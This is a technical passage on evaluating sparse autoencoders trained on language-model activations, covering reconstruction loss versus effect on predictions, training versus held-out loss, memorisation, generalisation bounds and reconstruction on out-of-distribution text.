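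Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with more realistic random errors. They generated two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the difference to the size of the SAE's error. This error is random but tends to lie in the directions in which real activations vary. They also tried the difference between two real activations, with similar results.

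These errors changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly the same across SAEs with different L0 values, but they matched less closely at other layers. An earlier study by Heimersheim and Mendel also used realistic activations, but it moved each activation towards another one. This partly subtracts the original activation, which does extra damage and makes an SAE's errors look less harmful by comparison. Lee and Heimersheim's method avoids this problem.

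Most of Gurnee's gap therefore seems to come from the comparison he chose. In GPT-2 small, an SAE's error is roughly as harmful as a realistic change of the same size. The differences between layers are still unexplained, and Lee and Heimersheim tested no other language model.

However, their result doesn't make squared error a reliable guide to the model's output, because the two kinds of random error are the same size but one changes the predictions much more than the other. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports a similar problem for the MLP outputs of several language models, where the size of a random change was only weakly correlated with its effect on the loss.

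A better predictor in that paper was the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the model's loss fastest. For a small error δ,

$$\text{change in loss} \approx g \cdot \delta.$$

Two reconstruction errors of the same length have the same squared error, but to a first approximation, an error along the gradient of the model's loss changes that loss, while one perpendicular to the gradient does not. This approximation worked best for small changes and in later layers. *Features that Make a Difference* argues that SAE errors are generally small enough for the approximation to be useful in training.

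### Training on something other than squared error

The most direct response is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output, as Dan Braun and colleagues did in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Their end-to-end SAE minimizes a sparsity penalty plus the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

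An SAE trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations has no reason to reproduce parts of the activation that don't affect the output. It needs fewer active latents than an ordinary SAE for a similar rise in cross-entropy, but it reproduces the direction of the activation much less accurately. Its reconstructions might also lead to the right predictions through computations in later layers that the original model doesn't use. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues tried a second version that also penalizes reconstruction errors in later layers. This version reproduced activations in the SAE's own layer about as poorly as the first.

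Lee and Heimersheim tested whether these SAEs find the directions that matter most to the model by adding latent directions to activations in GPT-2 small and measuring how much the predictions changed. At an L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end SAE's latents had the least effect, and an ordinary SAE's latents had at least as much effect as those of the version that penalizes errors in later layers. They suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through activation space, including parts the model hardly uses. They also caution that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

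Training end to end also takes more compute, because every step runs the rest of the language model. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Adam Karvonen that a short final stage of training on both KL divergence and squared error can recover much of the benefit with less compute.

Deshpande's own method is designed to preserve what a linear readout could learn from the activations. A linear readout is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, fitted to predict a label such as whether a text is in French. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE halves the first activation and reproduces the second exactly, while another does the reverse, so their squared errors are equal. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, can fit a readout to a label that is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. With a suitable penalty,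 the readout's prediction for the first token is 0.5 when fitted to the original activations, 0.2 when fitted to the first SAE's reconstructions, and 0.5 when fitted to the second's. Only the second SAE preserves this readout, though the first would be the one to preserve it if the labels were swapped.

The decoder-preserving SAE adds a penalty for such differences, averaged over many random labels, to the usual squared error. The "decoder" in its name is the readout, not the SAE's own decoder. The squared error is still needed because the penalty alone would not rule out a rotated copy of the activations, which would support exactly the same readouts once they were refitted. The language model's later layers are not refitted, so a rotation could ruin its predictions.

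Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the new penalty applied to one SAE in each pair. On held-out activations, the penalty reduced the readout differences by 10.6% to 11.4%, while reconstruction error stayed the same or fell very slightly. The KL divergence of the model's predictions on ordinary web text was 1% to 2.6% lower. The penalty made each SAE training step about 21% slower on stored activations. A stronger penalty reduced the readout differences by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

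The gains did not extend to two other tests. GPT-2's accuracy at predicting which of two people a sentence should name next was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. In a pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents were slightly worse at recognizing 60 families of known concepts when the latents came from the decoder-preserving SAE.

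## How to compare training loss with held-out loss

An SAE could in principle reach a low reconstruction loss by storing its training activations instead of learning directions that also fit new ones. Researchers check for this by computing the loss on held-out activations, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, lists this check as a common step in SAE implementations.

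The generalisation gap is the difference between the two losses:

$$\text{gap} = L_{\text{held-out}}(w) - L_{\text{train}}(w)$$

Here *L* is the reconstruction loss and *w* is the SAE's weights, which must be the same in both terms. A positive gap means that the SAE reconstructs its training data better than new data. *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* (2020) defines the gap using the expected error over the whole source instead of the held-out loss. Nobody can compute that expectation for a language model's activations, because it covers every text the source might produce, but the held-out loss estimates it from a finite sample.

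### Gaps created by the calculation

Training and held-out losses are comparable only if they include the same terms. Suppose an SAE's training log ends at a total loss of 0.215, made up of an FVU of 0.180 and an L1 penalty of 0.035, and a separate script computes only the FVU on held-out documents, which is 0.186. The held-out FVU is 0.006 higher than the training FVU, but comparing it with the total training loss makes the SAE seem to do better on held-out data by 0.029. An auxiliary loss for dead latents in the training total would cause the same mistake.

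Even without the penalty, training and held-out FVUs may not be directly comparable, because the FVU divides the error by a variance that differs slightly between the two sets of documents. If the average squared error is 18 on both sets, but the variance is 100 on the training documents and 96 on the held-out ones, the FVUs are 0.180 and 0.1875 despite the equal errors. Using the training data's mean and variance in both calculations fixes this. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* takes a similar precaution by subtracting the mean of the training activations from its validation and test activations too.

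The rule for choosing active latents may also change between training and testing. After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold, which might activate fewer latents on average than the batch rule did. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 predicts an FVU of 0.374 for an SAE with 131,072 latents and *k* = 64, and 0.378 with *k* = 60. Those figures are for separately trained SAEs, but they suggest that losing four active latents could account for more than half of a 0.006 gap between training and held-out FVU.

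The choice of which tokens to exclude matters even more, because one massive activation can add more to the loss than thousands of ordinary ones. If the training code skips the first token of each text and the held-out script doesn't, the two losses are barely comparable.

Many training logs average the loss over recent steps, so the logged value can also lag behind the current weights. If the FVU fell steadily from 0.200 to 0.180 during the averaging window, the log would show 0.190, although the final weights reach 0.180. A held-out FVU of 0.186 would again look better than the training figure.

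The easiest way to avoid all these problems is to ignore the log and measure both losses afresh:

1. Before training, set aside whole documents and remove any that also appear in the training data.
2. Train the SAE and freeze its weights.
3. Pick a random sample of the training documents.
4. Run one script over both sets, with the same passage length, excluded tokens, activation rule, mean and variance. Have it report L0 for each set.
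5. Subtract the training FVU from the held-out FVU.

Holding out whole documents matters because tokens from the same document are not independent. Documents repeat names and phrases, and a language model's activation for one token depends on the tokens before it. If a document's tokens are split between the training and held-out sets, the SAE will be tested on activations that closely resemble those it trained on.

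Held-out activations can easily come from the same passages as the training activations. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the activations from all passages together and trained on only about four-fifths of them, so a typical passage had about 205 of its 250 activations used in training and 45 left over. Using the 1.8 billion leftover activations as a held-out set would test the SAE almost entirely on passages already used in training.

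Researchers who use the held-out documents to choose the sparsity penalty, or to decide when to stop training, need a third set for the final measurement. The SAE they pick will tend to do slightly better, by chance, on the documents they used to choose it than on new ones. The aircraft study split its images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

### Whether the gap is larger than the noise

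A gap of +0.006 might only reflect which documents happened to end up in the held-out set. Suppose there are 200 of them, and that the FVU varies from document to document with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of their average is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.0035.$$

The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.001 to +0.013, so the data are compatible with no gap. This calculation treats the training figure as exact, which is reasonable if it comes from many thousands of documents. If it also comes from only 200 documents with the same spread, the standard error of the gap rises to 0.005. Reducing the held-out standard error to 0.001 would take 2,500 documents.

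Counting tokens instead of documents makes the result look much more certain than it is. If each of the 200 documents has 500 tokens and the error has a standard deviation of 0.15 across tokens, the standard error over all 100,000 tokens seems to be only 0.0005, and the same gap of 0.006 looks like more than 12 standard errors. But if the tokens were independent, the document averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.15/√500, or about 0.007. Their standard deviation is 0.05, so the errors of tokens in the same document must be correlated.

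The formula above works for a plain average of document scores but not for a pooled FVU, which adds up all the errors before dividing and so gives more weight to long documents and long activations. The standard error of a pooled FVU can be estimated with a bootstrap. The researcher draws 200 documents at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates the pooled FVU, and does this about a thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

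### Why a match is expected after a single pass

If an SAE trains on each activation only once, the loss in its training log is already an estimate of the held-out loss. At each step *t*, the training code does three things:

1. It takes a new batch of activations, $B_t$.
2. It computes the loss on that batch with the current weights, $w_t$.
3. It updates the weights to lower the loss.

The weights in step 2 depend only on earlier batches, so the new batch might as well be held-out data. If the batches are independent samples from the source,

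$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{B_t}(w_t)\,\big|\,w_t\big] = L_{\text{source}}(w_t).$$

The reconstruction loss at step 2 is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for those weights, but the loss on the same batch after the update is biased because the weights have adapted to that batch.

A match between this logged loss and the held-out loss is a useful check on the code, but it gives almost no evidence about memorisation. The log records performance only on new batches, so it would not show whether the SAE had memorised earlier ones. To test for memorisation, the researcher has to compute the loss on old training documents with the final weights, as in the procedure above.

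The argument fails when the data aren't really new. This is most obvious when an SAE goes through its dataset several times, since from the second pass onwards each batch has already influenced the weights. Duplicate text has the same effect within a single pass, as does spreading one document's tokens over many batches. By the end of training in Bricken and colleagues' setup, a new activation typically came from a passage that had already supplied about 200 activations. Their logged loss therefore estimates the error on new tokens from passages already used in training, which could be lower than the error on new passages.

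Two papers from 2023 differ on reusing data. Bricken and colleagues never repeated an activation and say this was important for the best results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes, and larger dictionaries took longer to converge. The repeats probably caused little memorisation, because there was a lot of data for each weight in the SAE. Each activation in the residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, so even 5 million activations supply hundreds of numbers per weight for a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

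Reusing data can harm an SAE without creating a gap between training and held-out loss. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents seemed to depend on how redundant the dataset was, and they mention repeated passes over the data and too many tokens from each passage. An SAE with many dead latents may reconstruct its training data and new data equally badly.

### When memorisation becomes possible

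Comparing the number of weights in the SAE with the amount of training data gives a rough sense of the risk. An SAE with 24,576 latents and 768-dimensional activations has about 19 million weights in its encoder and 19 million in its decoder.

| Training activations | Numbers in the data | Numbers per weight | Average uses of each latent at *k* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 230 billion | about 6,100 | about 390,000 |
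| 100,000 | 77 million | about 2 | about 130 |

In the larger dataset, a typical latent's direction is fitted to hundreds of thousands of activations, so it can reflect little of what is peculiar to any one of them. In the smaller dataset, about 130 activations determine a direction with 768 coordinates, so the direction will probably fit those activations better than new ones.

Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, describe the extreme case where the dictionary is as large as the dataset. Each sample can then be represented by itself with no error, but performance on new samples "is likely to disappoint".

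A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 could memorize its training set. Suppose it has 24,576 latents and trains on 24,576 different activations, each of length 1. If each latent uses a different activation as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, the dot product is exactly 1 for the matching activation and lower for all the others. The SAE therefore always selects the right latent, and the training error is zero. If the activations pointed in random directions, the best match for a new one would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, leaving an FVU of about 0.98. Real activations have far more structure, so a dictionary of copies would do better on them, but its held-out loss would still be much higher than its training loss.

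*Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) shows memorisation in a small autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, trained on points on a circle. After 100,000 passes over 12 points, the network had memorised them but did poorly on a test set of 1,000. With 20 points, a version with a different activation function reproduced the whole training set and did well on the test set. With about 100 points or more, even that version couldn't memorise them all. Zero training error therefore doesn't prove overfitting, and detecting it requires comparing training error with error on new data.

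There is some evidence of overfitting in work on language models, but little of it is quantitative. Bricken and colleagues tried standard dictionary learning methods before settling on SAEs and report that these methods "had significant issues with overfitting", but they don't give training and held-out losses for them. They also found that training SAEs on more data made the latents subjectively sharper and easier to interpret, which was one reason they used 8 billion activations.

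A reader of Conjecture's 2022 interim report similarly asked whether its losses came from training or test data. One of the report's authors replied that they were training losses and that the language-model data had probably been too scarce. Conjecture used these losses to look for good settings, but a training loss can be low at a given setting partly because the SAE has memorised its data. The reply doesn't establish that these SAEs overfitted, however.

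In a recent example, the aircraft study trained an SAE on a small dataset of roughly 390,000 patch activations, 49 from each of about 8,000 images, and went through them 100 times. The SAE had 8,192 latents and each activation had 768 numbers, which gives about one weight for every 24 numbers in the data. The study split the data by image, so the training set contained no patches from test images.

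The paper reports an FVU of 0.0022 on test images but gives no training FVU to compare it with. Since FVU can't be negative, the test value can exceed the training value by at most 0.0022. The relative difference could still be large. If the training FVU were 0.0002, for example, the test FVU would be 11 times as high.

Even a tiny gap wouldn't show that this SAE had learned a good sparse dictionary. Its 8,192 latents are more than enough to copy all 768 coordinates of every activation exactly. Copying works equally well on every input, so an SAE that copies has no gap on any data. A small gap is informative only if L0 is low enough to rule out copying.

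The model under study can also cause a gap. In the aircraft study, the image classifier had been trained on the same 8,000 images as the SAE. A network may represent its training images differently from new ones. The test activations would then differ from those the SAE was trained on, which could raise the held-out loss even if the SAE had memorised nothing. The same could happen if an SAE's training text was in the language model's training data and the held-out text wasn't. Ideally, the model should have been trained on both sets or on neither.

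### What the theory guarantees

Several papers prove upper bounds on the gap between training and held-out loss in dictionary learning. The bounds hold for all dictionaries of a given size at once, so they cover the one that training finds.

Vainsencher and colleagues assume that the activations and the dictionary directions all have length 1, and that the absolute values of the latents on each input add up to at most λ. (This λ is a cap, not the weight of the L1 penalty.) If the *N* training activations are independent samples from the source, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-x}$, every dictionary of *n* directions in *d* dimensions satisfies

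$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{dn\,\ln(4\lambda\sqrt{N})}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{x}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{4}{N}}.$$

The error here is the unsquared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. It lies between 0 and 1, because setting every latent to zero gives an error of 1.

The proof combines three ideas:

1. For any single dictionary chosen in advance, the average error over many independent samples is very likely to be close to the expected error.
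2. There are infinitely many dictionaries, but a finite collection is enough to have a member close to each of them. For an accuracy of ε, a collection of $(4\lambda/\varepsilon)^{dn}$ will do.
3. The chance that any member of the collection has a misleading average is at most the sum of the separate chances. Keeping this sum small requires more data as the collection grows, and the logarithm of its size is proportional to *dn*.

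For the SAE in the table above, *dn* is about 18.9 million. With a cap of λ = 10, the formula limits the gap to about 0.65 for 300 million activations and about 30 for 100,000. Since the error can't exceed 1, the limit of 0.65 is barely informative and the limit of 30 is useless. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 would take about 1.7 trillion activations, over 40 times as many as Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE.

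Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a version for exactly *k* active latents, which is closer to a TopK SAE, but it requires the dictionary's directions to be nearly perpendicular. For any latent, the absolute dot products between its direction and any *k* − 1 others must add up to less than 1. A dictionary of 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions is far from meeting this condition for *k* = 32. The absolute dot products average about 0.03, but the 31 largest for a typical latent add up to nearly 4.

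Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, extend this approach to many other penalties and to activations without a maximum length. Their cost is half the squared error plus any penalty. For activations of length at most 1 and the same cap on the latents, the allowed gap is

$$\eta = 2c\sqrt{\frac{\beta \ln N}{N}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\beta + x}{N}}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8}}, \qquad \beta = dn\,\ln(6\sqrt{8}\,\lambda).$$

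With 300 million activations, this is about 2 for the example SAE, although the loss can never exceed 0.5. Gribonval and colleagues call their argument "standard but somewhat crude". They find that it needs more samples than earlier results for principal component analysis, by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions.

These limits are loose partly because they must hold for the worst dictionary, including one that copies as many training activations as possible. They also leave out two things that could make a real SAE's gap larger. They assume the best possible latent values for every activation, but an SAE has to learn an encoder with another 19 million weights. They also assume that samples are independent, but tokens from the same document are related.

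The formulas are more useful for showing how the gap scales. *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* says such bounds are on the order of $\sqrt{dn \ln N / N}$. Ignoring the logarithm, an SAE twice as wide needs twice as much data for the same guarantee, and halving the allowed gap takes four times as much. Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a bound that falls faster, roughly as 1/*N*, if the expected error is allowed to exceed the training error by a constant factor. This second bound contains a constant of 480², and they say its main significance is not in the numbers.

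A much stronger guarantee is available once training is over, because it has to cover only one SAE instead of every possible dictionary. Suppose that each held-out document's error lies between 0 and 1 and that there are *M* independent documents. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the held-out loss is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2M}}$$

of the expected loss with probability at least 95%. This is about 0.10 for 200 documents and 0.004 for 100,000, and it doesn't depend on the SAE's width at all. The standard error gives a tighter range when the documents vary little, though it is only an approximation.

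Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a trained SAE to bound the generalization gap of the language model rather than that of the SAE. They run the model on the SAE's reconstructions and base their complexity measure on the latents that are ever active instead of on the model's weights. The measure is *P* ln(*en*/*P*), where *n* is the total number of latents and *P* is the number ever active. With 10,000 active latents out of 24,576, it is about 19,000, while GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. Their bound becomes better than random guessing with about 50,000 evaluation samples.

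They admit that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model's loss would give a tighter bound, and say that theirs is meant to connect generalisation with sparsity. Because they treat the SAE as fixed, their result doesn't bound the gap between the SAE's own training and held-out loss.

### Memorisation that the average hides

An SAE can memorise some of its training data without a noticeable gap between average training loss and average held-out loss. Latents that rarely fire are the most likely to memorise, because each has only a few activations to learn from.

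Suppose an SAE trains on a million activations, and that 1,000 of its latents have each memorised three of them. The normalised error on these 3,000 activations is 0.02. Comparable tokens are just as common in the held-out documents, but there the error is 0.60. These tokens make up 0.3% of the data, so they add

$$0.003 \times (0.60 - 0.02) \approx 0.0017$$

to the gap. That is half the standard error in the example with 200 documents, so nobody would notice it. Yet 1,000 latents would be useless on new text, and anyone who labelled them from their training examples would be describing accidents.

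In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, the latents' firing rates formed two groups, one around once in 100,000 tokens and the other around once in 10 million. Over their 8 billion training activations, a latent in the higher-rate group fires about 80,000 times, and one in the lower-rate group about 800 times. With only 100,000 training activations, a latent in the higher-rate group would fire about once, and its direction could be a copy of that one activation.

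To look for this kind of memorisation, a researcher can group the latents by how often they fire and compare the errors on training and held-out tokens within each group. Checking rare latents one at a time needs a very large held-out set. A latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in 200 documents of 500 tokens each. Grouping helps because 5,000 such latents together fire about 5,000 times in the same documents.

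A low firing rate alone is not evidence of memorisation. Bricken and colleagues found that almost all the latents in the group that fired more often were interpretable, while almost none in the rarer group were. They suspect that the rarer group comes from the training process rather than from anything in the language model. They also expect larger models to have many real features that are rare, and think that finding them might require training the SAE on a substantial fraction of the model's own training text. For such features, a small dataset may give the SAE nothing to generalise from.

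### What each result permits one to conclude

The table below applies when the training and held-out data come from the same source. Matching losses are evidence that the SAE can reconstruct new samples from that source, but they do not test generalisation beyond the training distribution. An SAE trained on educational web pages could have the same loss on other educational web pages and still reconstruct computer code badly. Matching losses also don't show that training has finished, since latents can keep changing after both losses have settled.

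"Low" and "high" are relative to other SAEs for the same layer with the same width and L0.

| Result | Likely causes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses low, no clear gap | The SAE has learned structure that is common throughout the source. Alternatively, the two sets share documents, or L0 is so high that the SAE nearly copies its input. | If the documents are separate and L0 is low, the SAE reconstructs new samples from this source well on average. Rare latents may still have memorised their data. |
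| Both losses high, no clear gap | The SAE has had too little training, has many dead latents or suffers from shrinkage. | Memorisation is not the main problem. Better training may help, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause. |
| Held-out loss clearly higher | The SAE has memorised scarce or repeated data. Alternatively, the held-out documents are harder, the language model knows the training text better, or the two calculations differ. | If the calculations match, the training loss makes the SAE look better than it is on new data. The held-out loss is the one to report. Blaming memorisation requires ruling out the other causes. |
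| Held-out loss clearly lower | The training figure includes a penalty or lags behind the weights, the held-out documents are easier, or L0 is higher on them. | This is not evidence of unusually good generalisation. The researcher should remeasure both losses with one script and check whether the held-out documents are typical of the source. |

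## How reconstruction holds up on data unlike the training data

Testing an SAE on held-out data from its training source doesn't show how well it will reconstruct activations from other data. An SAE trained on English web pages may later have to reconstruct activations from chemistry problems, Japanese text or chatbot conversations. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution, meaning it differs from the SAE's training data in source or kind.

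An SAE could generalise to new data in two senses. Its reconstruction error could stay low, and its latents could keep the meaning they had on the training data. Most published experiments measure only the error, but either can happen without the other. Suppose someone labels a latent "Korean text" because only Korean activates it in the training data, but it really responds to any non-Latin script. It might fire on Russian text and improve the reconstruction, so the error would be low even though the label is wrong. A latent for legal citations could also keep its exact meaning on chemistry text while the error is high, because no latent covers the chemistry.

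### What to measure on the new data

The basic test is to freeze the SAE and run the same script on two sets of documents, one held out from the training source and one from the new source. The script should report squared error, FVU, L0 and the rise in downstream loss for each set, because any one of these can be misleading on its own.

If the average squared error is 20 on both sets, but the activations have a variance of 100 on the training source and 50 on the new one, the FVU rises from 20/100 = 0.20 to 20/50 = 0.40. It doubles even though the reconstructions are, on average, as close to the activations as before. If the error on the new source is instead 40 and the variance 200, the FVU stays at 0.20 even though the error has doubled. Readers therefore need both the squared error and the FVU to compare reconstruction on the two sources.

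Unlike in a comparison within one source, the FVU here should use the new data's own mean. If it used the training mean, an SAE could get a good score by capturing only the difference between the two sources' means.

L0 can change as well. An SAE with a fixed threshold may activate more latents on unfamiliar input, which would normally lower the error.

These numbers still don't show whether a high error comes from the SAE or the data. A reference SAE with the same width and L0, trained on the new source and tested on documents held out from it, can help distinguish the two. In the example with an error of 20 and a variance of 50, the reference SAE might have an error of 19, or an FVU of 0.38. The new data would then be hard to reconstruct, and the original SAE would be nearly as good as one trained on it. If the reference SAE's error were 8, or an FVU of 0.16, most of the original SAE's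 error would come from the mismatch between its training data and the new data.

### Specialised text and other languages

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) ran experiments close to this design in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B after layer 24, using educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and tested it on United Nations debates, chemistry text and Russian web pages. They also fine-tuned copies of the SAE on a billion tokens from each new source. These copies can serve as the reference because they have the same width as the original and about the same L0 on their own source. The table shows FVU, converted from the paper's explained variance, with L0 in brackets.

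| New source | Original SAE on the new source | Fine-tuned SAE on the new source | Fine-tuned SAE on general web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.307 (56) | 0.150 (50) | 0.485 (81) |
| Chemistry | 0.429 (47) | 0.163 (50) | 0.552 (95) |
| Russian | 0.545 (57) | 0.171 (50) | 0.483 (66) |

On UN debates, the original SAE had an FVU of 0.307, about twice the 0.150 of a fine-tuned SAE. The original's score is close to its 0.281 on general web text, where its L0 was 50, apparently because the debates are easier to reconstruct. Comparing only those two scores therefore hides most of the SAE's failure on the debates. On chemistry the original leaves 2.6 times as much error as the reference, and on Russian 3.2 times as much.

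The fine-tuned copies are an imperfect reference because they started from the original's weights and were trained on a billion more tokens, which might have lowered their error on any text. A fairer comparison would also train the original on another billion tokens of general text.

The last column shows the same failure in the other direction. After fine-tuning, each SAE reconstructed general web text much worse than the original did, despite using more latents per token. A higher L0 on new data therefore doesn't guarantee a lower error, and can be a sign that the wrong latents are firing.

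This SAE's explained variance differed widely by language, at 0.568 on Dutch, 0.559 on German, 0.510 on Polish and 0.348 on Japanese. But the Russian result did not carry over to another model. A publicly released SAE for Llama 3.1 8B explained 0.657 of the variance on Russian, compared with 0.672 on general text, and the larger drop was on chemistry, at 0.551. How much explained variance drops on a new source therefore depends on the model and SAE as well as the source.

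### Why the error rises

The usual explanation is that rare concepts get no latents. Training minimizes the average error over all tokens, so it favours latents that are often useful. Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent, and two features are not yet represented. Each missing feature adds 10 to the squared error of any token where it appears, but one appears on one token in 10,000 and the other on one in 10 million. A latent for the common feature would lower the average error by 0.001, and one for the rare feature by 0.000001, so training would favour the common feature.

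If the rare feature belongs to chemistry and appears on one in 50 tokens of a chemistry text, its absence adds 0.2 to the average error on that text. Fifty such missing features add 10, which raises the FVU by 0.10 if the variance is 100. The language model still represents these features, but the SAE has no directions for them, so their content is left in the difference between the activation and the reconstruction.

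Even very large dictionaries leave such gaps. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but its SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

Koriagin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the missing directions. Their method, SAE Boost, works as follows:

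1. Freeze the original SAE and compute its error, *e* = *x* − $\hat{x}$, on text from the new domain.
2. Train a small second SAE that reads *x* and predicts *e*. This one had 1,024 latents and used about five per token.
3. Add the prediction to the original reconstruction, giving $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$.

The second SAE's decoder has no bias, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction unless one of its latents fires.

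Adding the second SAE to the Qwen SAE lowered the FVU from 0.307 to 0.226 on UN debates, from 0.429 to 0.284 on chemistry and from 0.545 to 0.275 on Russian. The FVU on general text changed by less than 0.003. Extra capacity alone can't explain gains of this size. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 latents, and adding 1,024 more, or about 3%, lowered its FVU on chemistry from 0.449 to 0.298. The directions of the added latents mattered much more than how many were active. Letting the second SAE use about 50 latents per token on UN debates, instead of five, lowered the FVU only from 0.226 to 0.202.

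The new latents also seemed to represent concepts that the original SAE lacked. Koriagin and colleagues labelled one new latent "hydrogen chemistry", while the three most similar latents in the original SAE had labels about personal relationships, applications of compounds and synthetic processes.

The missing content also affects the language model's predictions. Qwen's cross-entropy on Russian was 4.716 with the original SAE's reconstructions and 2.060 with SAE Boost's. The paper describes these figures as changes in cross-entropy, but they are so large, even on general text, that they are probably raw losses. Either way, the original SAE's errors raised the loss on Russian by at least 2.66, assuming the boosted reconstructions don't improve on the model's own activations. That increase is equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 14. The corresponding minimums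 were 0.17 for chemistry and 0.19 for UN debates. The original SAE's FVU was far higher on chemistry than on the debates, so FVU would have been a misleading guide to which shift raised the model's loss more.

Training on a narrow domain from the start has a similar effect. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using 195,000 medical questions with their answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than *Gemma Scope* SAEs of comparable size and sparsity, and the language model also predicted text better from their reconstructions. A linear regression on the activations predicted less of their remaining error than it did for the *Gemma Scope* SAEs. This fits the explanation, because a missing direction leaves an error that a linear map can predict.

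O'Neill and colleagues compute explained variance with the formula that ignores constant offsets, which could only have favoured *Gemma Scope*, whose SAEs were tested on unfamiliar text. However, the medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of only about 50 million, so unless the comparison used separate text, they had the advantage of having already seen it. Memorisation is possible, since the widest medical SAE had about a million latents and only 23 activation values in the training data for each weight.

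### Other general text

Smaller shifts, from one broad collection of text to another, have smaller effects. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained separate TopK SAEs for each of five language models on each of three datasets: the Pile, the web collection FineWeb, and text the model had generated from only a start-of-text marker. They tested every SAE on all three datasets, as well as on OpenWebText and a collection of simple children's stories.

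A grid like this partly solves the problem of changing variance. All the SAEs tested on one dataset reconstruct the same activations, so they share the same variance and original model loss, and with TopK they also share the same L0. Differences in their results must come from the SAEs. When one SAE's FVU is compared across datasets, the variance and original model loss can change too.

SAEs trained on FineWeb raised the model's loss substantially more than those trained on the model's own text, and generally reconstructed other datasets less well. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own text. The Pile deliberately mixes many kinds of writing, including code and scientific papers, which may be why SAEs trained on it transfer better. The choice between two collections of ordinary text can therefore affect how well an SAE generalises, even when the model,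 width, L0 and number of training tokens are the same.

Cho and colleagues call text out-of-distribution if the language model itself hasn't learned to handle it, and they suspected that training an SAE on such text leads it to learn artefacts of the data. The grid can't show whether this happens, but it is still a fair test of how reconstruction transfers.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) trained an SAE for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a blend of 64% Pile, 35% chatbot conversations and 1% examples from research on misaligned models. They tested the SAEs on 200 held-out samples of the blend and on 500 documents from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and averaged the results over all layers.

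| Model and test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, training blend | 68.9 | 77.6% | 98.3% |
| Llama, WikiText | 70.5 | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, training blend | 64.6 | 86.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen, WikiText | 69.4 | 87.4% | 98.2% |

For Qwen, explained variance rose slightly on the new text, WikiText, but the unrecovered share of the loss doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%. The SAEs also used about five more latents per token on WikiText, which may have raised explained variance. Judged by explained variance alone, the SAEs did better on the unfamiliar text, although the model's predictions suffered more. The loss comparison is also uncertain, because the zero baseline can differ between the two texts.

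The shift was also mild, because the Pile includes English Wikipedia. Upadhyaya and Sikdar later used SAEs to study prompts in eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese. Results on English articles are weak evidence of how well an SAE reconstructs activations from those prompts. The results of Koriagin and colleagues for another SAE on the same Qwen model family are a reason to check.

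### From base models to chat models

Companies turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. An SAE trained on the base model receives different activations when reused on the chat model, both because the weights have changed and because people give the chat model different text. Running both models on the same passages isolates the effect of the weights, and testing on conversations as well shows the combined effect.

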